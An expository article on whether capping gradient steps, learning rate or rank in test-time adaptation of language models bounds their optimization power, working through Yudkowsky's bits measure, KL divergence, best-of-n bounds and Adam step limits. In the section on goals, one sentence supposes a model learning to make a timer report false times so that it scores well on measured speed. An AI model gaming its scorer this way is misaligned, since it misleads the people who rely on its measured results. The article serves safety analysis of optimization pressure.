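# Whether a Limit on Gradient Steps Limits the Optimization Power of Test-Time Adaptation

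## Test-time adaptation and the claim that a few steps keep it weak

Test-time adaptation means changing a machine-learning model's weights while the model is in use, using data from the query or stream it is handling. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output, and a large language model has billions of them. Ordinarily a developer trains the model, freezes the weights and serves the same copy to everyone. A frozen model can still do better on a hard question by reasoning for longer, or by producing many answers and choosing among them, but neither method changes its weights.

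*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the wider term "test-time learning" for any update, during deployment, to a stored state that the system then goes on using. This state can include prompts and external memory, but not the temporary states that ordinary inference produces anyway, such as a language model's cache of the text so far. When the update consists of gradient steps on the weights, it is usually called test-time training.

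Test-time adaptation predates the current generation of models. Saka's *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) describes an early form called dynamic evaluation, in which a language model takes gradient steps on the text it is reading. Krause and colleagues used it to lower one model's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 18.3 to 16.4. Interest has since grown quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) counts 87 papers on test-time adaptation, which it places between refining answers with frozen weights and retraining offline.

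A typical test-time adaptation takes a handful of steps at a low learning rate and leaves most of the weights unchanged. To judge whether a system that changes itself this little can optimize only weakly for any goal, the reader needs some knowledge of the mechanics.

### Loss, gradient and learning rate

Training uses a number called the loss to measure how badly the model is doing. A language model's loss usually comes from predicting text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69.

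The gradient is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone went up slightly. Moving every weight against its entry therefore lowers the loss, at least if the move is short, and one such move is a gradient step:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights before the step, $\theta'$ for the weights after it, and $\nabla L(\theta)$ for the gradient of the loss. The developer picks the learning rate $\eta$ (eta), which scales the length of the step.

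A toy case with a single weight shows what the learning rate does. Let the loss be $(\theta - 3)^2$, which is lowest at 3, and start at $\theta = 1$, where the loss is 4 and the gradient is −4. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$, the first step moves $\theta$ to 1.4 and the loss falls to 2.56. The second moves it to 1.72 and the loss falls to 1.64. With $\eta = 1.1$, the first step overshoots the minimum and lands at 5.4, where the loss is 5.76, and every later step overshoots by more. The gradient is the slope at the current point only, and the slope may be different where a long step lands.

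The rule above, with the gradient computed on a sample of the data, is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Many language-model systems instead use Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale each weight's step using running averages of that weight's past gradients. A learning rate of 0.0001 under AdamW therefore cannot be compared directly with one of 0.01 under SGD, and "small learning rate" means little unless the optimizer is specified.

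### LoRA, a thin correction to a frozen matrix

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, and updating all of them takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave a weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and add to it the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Gradient steps update only $A$ and $B$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, $A$ and $B$ together contain 131,072 numbers, about 0.8 percent of the roughly 16.8 million in the full matrix.

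Hu and colleagues fill $A$ with random values and $B$ with zeros, so the product is zero and the model begins its adaptation behaving exactly as it did before. They also multiply the product by a constant, $\alpha/r$, so that a developer who changes the rank has less retuning to do. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, a rank of 4 shrank the file that stores one adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Hu and colleagues point out that applying LoRA to every weight matrix and raising the rank to that of the original matrices roughly recovers ordinary fine-tuning. Discarding $A$ and $B$ undoes the adaptation.

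### One adaptation, from query to reset

*Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (Song, Seo and colleagues, 2026) presents QueST, a system that goes through the whole cycle for every question. One of the paper's easy examples is a request to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k).

Before answering, the model writes five practice problems modeled on the request, such as "simplify (9 − 4x) + (6x − 11)", each with a worked solution. It uses no outside data, and its solutions may be wrong. The loss is the next-token loss on those solutions, which depends on how much probability the model gives each token of a solution, given the practice problem.

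The system then attaches LoRA matrices of rank 16 to the model's attention layers (the parts that let each token draw on earlier ones) and takes 10 AdamW steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. It takes 40 steps for two sets of harder competition problems. Each step averages the gradient over four pairs, so 10 steps cover each of the five pairs about eight times. The adapted model then answers the original query, and the system restores the starting weights before the next one.

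Resetting the weights is a design choice. Song and colleagues would like to carry them over between queries so that the model could specialize in recurring problems, but they warn that errors would then accumulate and the model could drift. Niu and colleagues call adaptation with a reset episodic and adaptation without one continual. In a continual system, a cap of 10 steps per query does not limit the total number of steps, because each query starts from the weights left by the previous one.

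### What the model trains on

The methods sort into three families according to their training data.

The model trains on the input itself, such as text or an image, without labels. In Saka's experiments, a language model reads a document in chunks of 128 tokens and takes one SGD step on the next-token loss after each chunk. The weights return to their starting values when a new document begins.

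Some methods train the model on a few problems or passages that resemble the query, with solutions or continuations to imitate. QueST generates these examples, while Hardt and Sun retrieve them from a large corpus.

**Scored attempts at the task.** The model makes an attempt, a checker or reward function scores it, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In *LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025), a model generates easier variants of a single test integral and practices on them, with a numerical check scoring its answers. The model then answers the test integral and returns to its original weights.

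The third family also includes systems that practice directly on the one problem they have to solve, as Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) do in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* with 50 steps per problem. The score need not come from an outside check, either. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) lists a method by Zuo and colleagues that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. (It goes by the name TTRL, for test-time reinforcement learning, and so, confusingly, does Simonds and Yoshiyama's.)

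The families differ in how close the training signal is to a goal. Next-token loss on a novel measures how well the model predicts the novel, while a score for a correct integral or a fast program measures the outcome somebody wants, or at least a proxy for it.

### What developers cap, and why

Developers usually restrict the number of steps, the learning rate, and the set or rank of the weights they train. QueST restricts the rank. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) restricts the set by updating only the last matrix in each MLP, the feed-forward part of a transformer block. Saka does the same in only the last quarter of the blocks, which still leaves 453 million trainable weights in Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion. A low step cap can also allow many steps in total. One step per 128-token chunk comes to 250 steps over a 32,000-token book, so a step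 cap needs to specify how much use it covers.

The most obvious reason for the caps is that gradient steps take a lot of memory and time. Computing a gradient requires keeping intermediate results in memory that ordinary inference can discard. Niu and colleagues report that one vision model needs 832 megabytes to run and 5,165 to adapt with Tent, which trains only the normalization layers (small rescaling layers between the large matrices). The steps also take time while a user is waiting. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) updates only a small set of weights because gradient steps through a whole large model require a lot of computation and are hard to run in parallel.

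Adaptation can also be unstable. Saka adapted a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text instead of writing left to right, at the learning rate that had worked best for several ordinary language models. On the first book, the loss rose from 9.3 to 41.6, much like the toy weight that jumped over its minimum. At a rate about thirty times lower, and with a limit on the size of each update, the same model improved on every book. Training all the weights on only a few examples is also unstable, which is partly why Song and colleagues chose LoRA.

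The remaining reason is forgetting. An update that suits the current input can damage performance on other inputs, because they share the same weights. The damage accumulates in systems that never reset, particularly when a model trains on its own mistaken labels. Niu and colleagues advise developers to train the smallest set of parts that can absorb the change they expect, and to avoid large lasting updates when the feedback is poor or the update can't be rolled back.

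These are engineering reasons, but someone concerned with safety may also see the same caps as a limit on how hard the system optimizes. The concern is Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks what people want can stop tracking it once a system optimizes the measure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) models stronger optimization as keeping a smaller and smaller top fraction of candidates, ranked by a proxy (the measured stand-in for the true goal). If very large errors in the proxy are common enough relative to very good true outcomes, further optimization stops helping, and in the worst case it makes the true outcome worse. On this view, stopping early protects against that harm.

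Some experimental evidence supports that. In the simulated environments of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an early-stopping rule prevented the decline in every case, although it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the attainable reward on average. However, the rule computed its stopping point from how far the proxy could be from the true reward, which a fixed limit on steps does not take into account. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists a fixed limit on the number of updates as one way to constrain optimization pressure, along with a limit on how far behavior may drift, but cautions that the guarantees "depend on the quantity actually controlled."

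### The inference in three links

A step cap controls the number of times a program applies the update rule. The safety conclusion concerns what happens in the world. Three links have to join them:

1. Capped steps give a small weight change.
2. A small weight change gives a small behavior change.
3. A small behavior change gives weak optimization of outcomes.

The weight change is the difference between the adapted weights and the starting weights. Its size depends on the norm, the rule for turning a long list of differences into one number. Saka divides the length of the difference by the length of the original weights, counting only the trained ones, and gets about 0.2 percent for two Qwen3 models after they adapt to a book. The behavior change is the difference between the output distributions of the starting and adapted models, meaning the probabilities they give to the possible responses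 to the same prompt. Optimization power is roughly how improbable it would be to get an outcome at least as good under a stated baseline, such as the starting model.

Each link can hold or fail independently of the others because each depends on different facts. Whether a cap on steps keeps the weights close to their starting values depends on the update rule and the size of the gradients. Whether nearby weights give similar outputs depends on the network and the starting weights. Whether similar output distributions lead to similarly good outcomes depends on the goal and on how rare good outcomes were before adaptation. A proof that ten steps can move the weights only a limited distance would not settle the other two questions.

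If a link in the chain breaks, the argument from the cap fails, but the adaptation might still be weak for some other reason. Weights can move a long way and leave the outputs almost unchanged, and outputs can change a great deal without improving. A developer can also directly limit how far the output distribution may move from the starting model's. The argument then no longer depends on the first two links, but it still depends on the third.

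## How optimization power is measured

To call an adaptation a weak optimizer, one needs a scale of strength. The best-known scale comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, who set it out in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Take the outcome a system achieved, find the probability that an outcome at least as good would have come about without the system, and convert that probability to bits:

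$$\text{power}(x) = -\log_2 \Pr_{y \sim p}\,[\,y \text{ is at least as good as } x\,]$$

Here $p$ is the baseline, the probability distribution over outcomes without the optimizer. If all outcomes are equally likely, the probability is the share of outcomes that are at least as good.

Suppose 1,024 programs would do a certain job, and a system has to produce one of them. If it produces the fastest, only one program in 1,024 is at least as fast, so the system scores 10 bits. The second fastest would score 9 bits, and the 512th fastest would score 1 bit. Each extra bit means that half as many outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved. In *Optimization*, from the same year, Yudkowsky counts hitting a one-in-a-million target as 20 bits.

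### The goal and the baseline both change the score

If the fastest of 1,024 programs is the 256th shortest, it scores 10 bits for speed but 2 bits for brevity. The measurer also has to choose the goal before seeing the result, because any outcome ranks first in some ordering. Thirty coin flips always produce a sequence with a probability of about one in a billion, but that doesn't mean the coin exerted 30 bits of optimization power. Yudkowsky's test for a supposed goal is whether assuming it makes the system's future behavior easier to predict.

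When a model adapts by practicing on scored attempts, the scoring function determines how outcomes are ranked. A model that learns to make the timer report false times could therefore show 10 bits of optimization power on measured speed and none on actual speed.

The baseline matters just as much. The fastest of 1,024 programs scores 10 bits against a random draw, but only 3 bits against a language model that writes it in an eighth of its attempts. Yudkowsky noticed a version of this in how people judge machines. People aren't impressed by a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would struggle to find it, because they already assume a base level of intelligence.

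Matt MacDermott and a co-author reviewed several measures of this kind in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), using a "default distribution" as the baseline. One commenter on the paper argued that choosing the default is the whole problem. For example, getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, and a baseline that captures this difference already contains most of the information the measure was meant to provide. This seems a fair complaint about measuring optimization in general, but test-time adaptation is an easier case because the starting model still exists and anyone with access can sample from it.

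### Steps are a cost, and power is a result

Yudkowsky's formula does not include steps, samples or computing time. A commenter on *Optimization* objected that exhaustive search would then usually count as the best algorithm, since it always finds the top outcome eventually. The same dispute came up in the comments on Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), where the reply was that a limit on resources affects the outcome if one scores a particular system with its hardware and deadline. Exhaustive search then gets a low score if it runs out of time before finding anything, and an algorithm without a specified machine and deadline has no definite score.

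Yudkowsky suggested measuring intelligence, as distinct from optimization power, by dividing the bits of optimization by the resources used. He borrowed a remark from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who thought programmers should count lines of code as lines spent. Gradient steps likewise count as resources used. An adaptation that gains 10 bits in 10 steps is a hundred times as efficient as one that gains 10 bits in 1,000 steps, but the two achieve equally improbable results. How far a step cap limits the result therefore depends on how many bits each step can gain, which the cap does not set.

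A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence* added that dividing optimization power by resources makes sense only for intermediate goals, where the system can use the resources it saves for something else. For safety, the undivided figure is usually the relevant one, because using fewer resources to cause a harm doesn't make the harm smaller.

Bits also don't measure how much computation a problem requires. Another comment under Armstrong's post compared subtraction with a hard logic puzzle. The two problems can be set up so that a random guess is equally unlikely to solve either, even though a pocket calculator can do the subtraction.

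### How rare an outcome is, and how good

Armstrong had a different worry, that the measure captures how hard an outcome is to hit but not how much better it is than the alternatives. He saw no reason to fear an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A commenter replied that in such a case the problem offers little room for improvement. If half of all solutions already score 0.99 out of a possible 1, another hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

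The opposite case is a more serious problem for inferring safety from a low score. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. If the two positions are equally likely beforehand, forcing the switch into one takes exactly 1 bit. A few bits can matter enormously when ordinary behavior already comes close to a very good or very bad outcome.

An obvious fix is to use utilities, numbers that express how good each outcome is, instead of only a ranking. Utilities, like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, have no natural zero or unit, so changing either shouldn't change the score. MacDermott and his co-author tried replacing the share of probability with the share of expected utility, counting utility upward from the worst outcome. The resulting score stays the same under any choice of zero or unit, but it depends on how bad the worst outcome is, even if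 that outcome can't happen. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, achieving the best one scores 0.81 bits. Adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000 raises the score to 1.58 bits.

They also considered a proposal by John Wentworth, who turns a utility function into a probability distribution by giving exponentially more probability to better outcomes. Maximizing expected utility is then the same as minimizing the expected length, in bits, of a description of the outcome. The equivalence holds, but an extra bit of optimization is just an extra unit of utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles the bits.

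### Six conditions that lead back to expected utility

In a follow-up post, MacDermott and his co-author wrote down what they wanted from a measure. It would compare the default distribution with the distribution that an action brings about, given a utility function, and satisfy six formal conditions:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score alone.
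- So does adding the same number to every utility.
- An action that leaves expected utility unchanged scores zero.
- An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
- If a coin toss decides between two actions, the score is the average of the two actions' scores.

They added an informal condition, that the measure be "interesting and not weird." It should offer some insight that expected utility doesn't already provide.

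The six formal conditions more or less rule out an interesting new measure. The averaging condition forces the score to be the expected value of some number attached to each outcome. Since higher expected utility must always mean a higher score, the expected value of that number has to rank every gamble exactly as expected utility does. By a standard theorem, the number must then be utility with a different zero and unit. One formula that meets the conditions is the gain in expected utility divided by the gap in utility between the best and worst outcomes, which is a sound measure but hardly a new theory of optimization. The result is not a strict impossibility proof, because "interesting" has no formal definition and a cleverer choice of unit might still qualify. MacDermott and his co-author treat it as moderately strong evidence against finding an interesting measure.

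Yudkowsky's measure avoids this problem by failing three of the six conditions. It can jump when two outcomes swap places in the ranking, give a positive score when expected utility hasn't changed, and score the worse of two actions higher. With the same three equally likely outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4, an action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives the best or the worst outcome with equal probability has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits on average.

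Even without optimizing, a system that draws at random from the 1,024 programs scores about 1.44 bits on average, because some draws are lucky. Anyone using the measure on an adapted model should therefore score the starting model the same way and compare the two.

### KL divergence and the least disturbance that would do

Garrabrant's proposal, which the follow-up post presents, gives up the averaging condition and keeps the other five. It relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use it to compare a modified language model with the model it came from. For an adapted model $q$ and a starting model $p$ answering the same prompt, it is

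$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y)\, \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The density ratio is the probability of an output under the adapted model divided by its probability under the starting model. KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the outputs the adapted model produces. It is zero if the two models give every output the same probability, and positive otherwise. It is usually measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

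OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses KL divergence to measure how much optimization has taken place, and gives a case that connects this measure to Yudkowsky's bits. Suppose a system keeps sampling from $p$ until an output falls in some target set, then returns that output. The KL divergence of the distribution of returned outputs from $p$ is minus the logarithm of the set's probability under $p$. If the target set contains only the fastest of the 1,024 programs, both measures give 10 bits.

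KL divergence takes no account of a goal, however. A model that has started answering every question in French lies far from its starting point without being any better at arithmetic. Scott Garrabrant's idea was to credit only the movement that the result required. Among all distributions whose expected utility is at least as high as the one achieved, find the one closest to the default, and use that distance as the score:

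$$\min_{p'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') \quad \text{where } p' \text{ is at least as good as the achieved distribution}$$

Any further movement adds nothing to the score. When an action lowers expected utility below its default level, a second formula measures the smallest change that would restore that level and counts it as negative. Because the measure drops the averaging condition, it can assign bits only to a whole distribution, not to a single outcome.

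The follow-up post puts the default distribution first inside the KL divergence, the reverse of the usual order for adapted models. The order makes a large difference. In the table below, only the fastest of the 1,024 programs has any value, and an optimizer raises the chance of producing it from 1 in 1,024. Scores are in bits.

| Chance of the fastest program | Yudkowsky's measure, on average | KL divergence, adapted model first | Garrabrant's measure |
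|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,024 (no change) | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.99 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | infinite |

The divergence is infinite because a completely certain model gives zero probability to outputs that the default produces nearly all the time. With the adapted model as the first argument, the divergence for the same certainty is 10 bits. Garrabrant's minimum also works in that order, and the KL divergence of the adapted model from the starting model is then an upper limit on it, because the adapted model's distribution is one of those the minimum is taken over.

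### Best-of-n sampling as a reference case

The simplest way to optimize with a frozen model is to draw $n$ answers, score them all and keep the best. The selection changes the distribution of the final answer, and the size of the change has a formula:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

To derive the formula, we label each possible answer by the fraction $t$ of the model's answers that score no higher, so the best answers have $t$ near 1. If there are no ties, $t$ for a single answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. All $n$ answers fall below $t$ with probability $t^n$, so the best of them has density $n t^{n-1}$, which is also the density ratio. The logarithm of this ratio is $\ln n + (n-1)\ln t$. Since $\ln t$ averages $-1/n$ for the best answer, the logarithm averages $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is the formula.

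Yuksekgonul and colleagues provide a realistic value of $n$. Their system generates 512 rollouts at each of its 50 training steps, or 25,600 in total, and they compare it with the best of 25,600 answers from the same model with frozen weights. For that comparison model,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 10.15 - 1.00 = 9.15 \text{ nats} \approx 13.2 \text{ bits}$$

The base-2 logarithm of $n$ is 14.6 bits. A system that always returned an answer from the top 1/25,600 of the distribution would be that far from the starting model. Best-of-n falls about 1.44 bits short because its result depends on chance. In about 37 percent of runs, none of the 25,600 answers is in the top 1/25,600.

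Every doubling of $n$ adds about 1 bit, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of bits. OpenAI estimates that 10 nats takes around 60,000 samples, and uses reinforcement learning to go beyond that. It also warns that "not all nats are equal." At small KL divergences, best-of-n improves the model more per nat than reinforcement learning does, so two systems equally far from the starting model may have improved by different amounts.

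Many papers had treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound in general. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Drawing more samples can at most make it produce the good output every time, so the true KL divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats. The formula gives 9.15 nats when $n$ is 25,600. Their analysis shows that the formula is accurate when all the scores differ and each output is so improbable that samples almost never repeat. A scorer that only marks answers right or wrong creates ties, which again limits the KL divergence. If the starting model is right once in a thousand attempts, selecting for correctness can't move it more than 6.9 nats, or 10 bits.

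*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound beyond finite sets of outputs and shows that equality holds when each output has its own score and the scores vary continuously, with no gaps or clumps. With the order reversed, so that the starting model comes first, the bound is $n - 1 - \ln n$. For 25,600 samples this is about 25,589 nats, so a KL figure means little without the order of the two models.

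### The starting model as the baseline

Other theoretical work on optimization often uses a much weaker baseline. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), a later paper by MacDermott and other co-authors, measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats optimization pressure as a parameter that controls how far a system may move from a uniform choice among policies. Both baselines suit questions about an entire agent, but a trained language model may look like a strong optimizer on either one before it takes any test-time steps.

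The natural baseline is the starting model's distribution of answers to the same query, because comparing against it isolates what the adaptation contributes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimizer in a way that fits this baseline. The optimizer takes a goal, an initial distribution and a number $k$ for its power. At $k = 0$ it returns the initial distribution. As $k$ grows, the expected value of the goal never falls, and the probability eventually concentrates on the best outcomes. In one version, the optimizer multiplies the probability of each outcome $x$ by $e^{k g(x)}$, where $g(x)$ is its value, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the fastest program is worth 1 and the other 1,023 are worth 0, a $k$ of 6.93 raises its chance from 1 in 1,024 to one half. $k$ isn't in bits, and it depends on the units of $g$.

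Measuring from the starting model also leaves out any power that model already has. Suppose that random text would solve a problem with probability $2^{-1000}$, that the starting model solves it in one attempt out of eight, and that the adapted model solves it reliably. Each solution then counts as 3 bits measured from the starting model and 1,000 bits measured from random text, of which the starting model accounts for 997. The 3 bits measure only what adaptation added. For a dangerous problem, such as how to break into a bank, the total matters more.

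The baseline also has to specify the number of attempts. Suppose the starting model reaches some result once in $2^{20}$ tries. Compared with a single attempt, the result is worth 20 bits. A frozen model with 25,600 attempts would find it about 2.4 percent of the time, so compared with best-of-25,600 it is worth only 5.4 bits. The other 14.6 bits can come from sampling, which needs no gradient steps. Confirming the 20 bits would take well over a million samples from the starting model. Yudkowsky conceded from the beginning that nobody can calculate the exact number for most real problems.

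In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how much a frozen model can do with a search procedure around it. They took two systems that search for record-breaking mathematical constructions while training the model on its own attempts, one of them by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, and ran the same searches with the weights frozen. On one problem, where higher is better, the larger model reached 0.9591 with weight updates and 0.9537 without them. Weight updates gave the better score in seven of the nine pairings of model and problem, and frozen weights did in the other two. Liu and colleagues copied the weight-update scores from the original papers instead of rerunning those systems, so the very small differences deserve little trust.

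They also tried keeping the weights frozen and giving the model an external memory, where it writes down lessons from failed attempts and ideas from successful ones for use in later prompts. This version beat the weight updates in all nine pairings, and in their efficiency comparison it used about 83 to 85 percent less computation than training. It took no gradient steps, so a step cap would not have restricted it.

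## What caps on steps, learning rate and rank do to the weights

The first inference in the argument, that a capped number of steps means a small weight change, can be checked mostly by arithmetic. The answer differs for SGD and Adam.

### Plain gradient descent

If $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_t$ the gradient at step $t$, the weight change after $T$ SGD steps is

$$\theta_T - \theta_0 = -\eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t$$

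The length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths, so

$$\|\theta_T - \theta_0\| \le \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|g_t\|$$

Here $\|\cdot\|$ is the ordinary length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The weights reach this limit only if every gradient points the same way, because otherwise the steps partly cancel.

The developer chooses $\eta$ and $T$ but not the gradients. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 makes the first step 1,000 times as long. Gradients can also grow during a run. At a learning rate of 1.1, the toy weight from earlier goes from 1 to about −9.4 in ten steps. This can also happen in real systems. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a language model that takes a gradient step on every token it reads, and warns that a step on a single token can "easily lead to gradient explosion by chance."

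The usual remedy is gradient clipping. The developer picks a maximum length $c$, and the program shortens any longer gradient to $c$ without changing its direction. No step can then be longer than $\eta c$, which gives a limit that the developer can calculate in advance:

$$\|\theta_T - \theta_0\| \le \eta\, T\, c$$

With $c = 1$, the toy weight is at about 3.6 after its ten steps. It has moved only 2.6 of the 11 that the formula allows, because most of its later steps cancel each other out.

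### Adam

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of past gradients and another, $v$, of their squares. Both start at zero, so the program corrects them for that, which gives $\hat m$ and $\hat v$. The step is

$$\Delta = -\eta\, \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the default settings of Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, each new gradient makes up a tenth of $m$ and a thousandth of $v$. These correspond to decay rates of $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$.

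In Adam's update, the gradient appears in the numerator and, squared under a root, in the denominator, so its scale cancels. A weight moves by $\eta$ at every step whether its gradient is always 5 or always 0.005. For the same reason, clipping doesn't change Adam's first step. If a weight's gradient keeps changing sign, $\hat m$ shrinks while $\hat v$ doesn't, and the steps get shorter.

Kingma and Ba say that each step is roughly at most $\eta$. As the worst case they give $(1-\beta_1)/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$ times $\eta$, about 3.2 times at the default settings, for a weight whose gradient was zero at every step before the current one. That is not quite the worst case. If a weight's gradient grows by 11 percent at every step, as it might in a run that is becoming unstable, Adam's step eventually approaches 7.3 times $\eta$. Akrout and Tweed (2021), in *On a Conjecture Regarding the Adam Optimizer*,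 prove a limit that comes to the same figure at the default settings, and *Generalization error bounds for iterative learning algorithms with bounded updates* (2023) gives it in closed form:

$$|\Delta| \le \eta\, \frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}\,\sqrt{1-\beta_1^2/\beta_2}} \approx 7.3\,\eta$$

The growing gradient comes as close to this limit as one likes, so no smaller limit covers every case.

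The largest possible step is much smaller in short runs. Dereich, Do and Jentzen (2026), in *Uniform a priori bounds and error analysis*, bound the step with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Evaluating the sums in their argument for the first ten steps gives at most about $1.04\,\eta$ for any one step. In Kingma and Ba's case, where a single nonzero gradient follows a run of zeros, the step is only $0.48\,\eta$ if that gradient arrives at step 10, and it exceeds $\eta$ only if the gradient arrives after more than 100 steps. Dereich and colleagues also note that large language model developers often set $\beta_2$ to 0.95, which lowers the worst case to about $1.2\,\eta$ for a run of any length.

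For a handful of steps, then, each weight moves by at most about $\eta T$. With $d$ trainable weights, the total length is at most about

$$\|\theta_T - \theta_0\| \lesssim \eta\, T \sqrt{d}$$

Ten Adam steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 move each weight by at most about 0.001. With 10 million trainable weights, the length of the total weight change is at most about $0.001 \times \sqrt{10{,}000{,}000} \approx 3.2$. Unlike the limit for SGD, this limit can be calculated without knowing anything about the loss or the gradients.

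AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fraction $\lambda\eta$ at each step. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and the same learning rate, that is one part in a million. Over a long run, weight decay restrains the weights, but only loosely. Xie and Li (2024) prove in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that if AdamW converges when each step uses the whole dataset, no weight ends up larger than $1/\lambda$ in absolute value. For $\lambda = 0.01$ that limit is 100, which is 5,000 times the size of a weight of 0.02.

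### A step count alone bounds nothing

Both limits depend on the number of steps and the learning rate only through their product, so halving $T$ and doubling $\eta$ leaves them unchanged. The table applies the Adam formula to a few settings.

| Steps | Learning rate | Trainable weights | Most one weight can move | Most the whole can move (length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 10 million | 0.001 | 3.2 |
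| 5 | 0.0002 | 10 million | 0.001 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 10 million | 0.001 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 million | 0.1 | 320 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 8 billion | 0.001 | 89 |

A cap of 10 gradient steps alone allows a weight change of any size. It limits the size of the change once the developer also caps the learning rate and, under SGD, the gradient norm.

The same change also looks large or small depending on the norm. In the first row, the largest change to any weight is 0.001, the length of the change is 3.2, and the sum of the absolute changes is 10,000. Comparing the change with the original weights gives a better sense of its size. If a typical weight is 0.02, the original 10 million weights have a length of 63, and the change is at most 5 percent of that.

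Actual changes usually stay well below the limit, because gradients from different data point in different directions and partly cancel. The weights of Saka's models had changed by only about 0.2 percent after hundreds of SGD steps on a book, so the first link, from a step cap to a small weight change, often holds in practice. When it does, the learning rate limits the change at least as much as the step cap does.

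A developer can also guarantee a small weight change by limiting it directly. After every step, the program measures how far the weights are from their starting values and, if the distance exceeds a chosen radius, moves them back to that radius. This works for any optimizer and any number of steps.

### An audit of one-step adaptation

One step is the tightest possible cap, and it has an odd effect under Adam. Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, audited a group of methods that adapt CLIP to one image at a time. CLIP is a model that matches images to written labels. The methods make 64 randomly cropped and flipped copies of the image, keep the copies on which CLIP is most confident, and average its predictions for them. Some then take a single AdamW step to make the average prediction more confident. These train only the 2,048 numbers that represent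 the prompt "a photo of a", and reset both the prompt and the optimizer before the next image.

Since the optimizer has no history, its first corrected averages are just the current gradient and its square:

$$\Delta = -\eta\, \frac{g}{|g| + \epsilon} \approx -\eta\, \operatorname{sign}(g)$$

Each of the 2,048 numbers changes by $\eta$, and the gradient determines only whether it goes up or down. The whole step has a length of $\eta\sqrt{2048} = 0.226$, which implies a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.005. The step is about a quarter as long as the vector that represents one word of the prompt.

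With Kingma and Ba's $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, a gradient of 1 and a gradient of 0.00001 produce steps that differ by 0.1 percent. An image that gives the model almost nothing to learn from therefore changes the prompt about as much as an image with a strong signal. The only exceptions are gradients near $\epsilon$ and gradients that low-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, which produce no step.

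Taking the sign also distorts the direction of the step, because a few large entries dominate CLIP's prompt gradient and the sign gives every entry equal weight. The cosine between the actual step and the direction of steepest descent was 0.028, so the two were nearly perpendicular. To a first approximation, the step of length 0.226 therefore lowers the loss only as much as a step of length 0.006 in the direction of steepest descent would.

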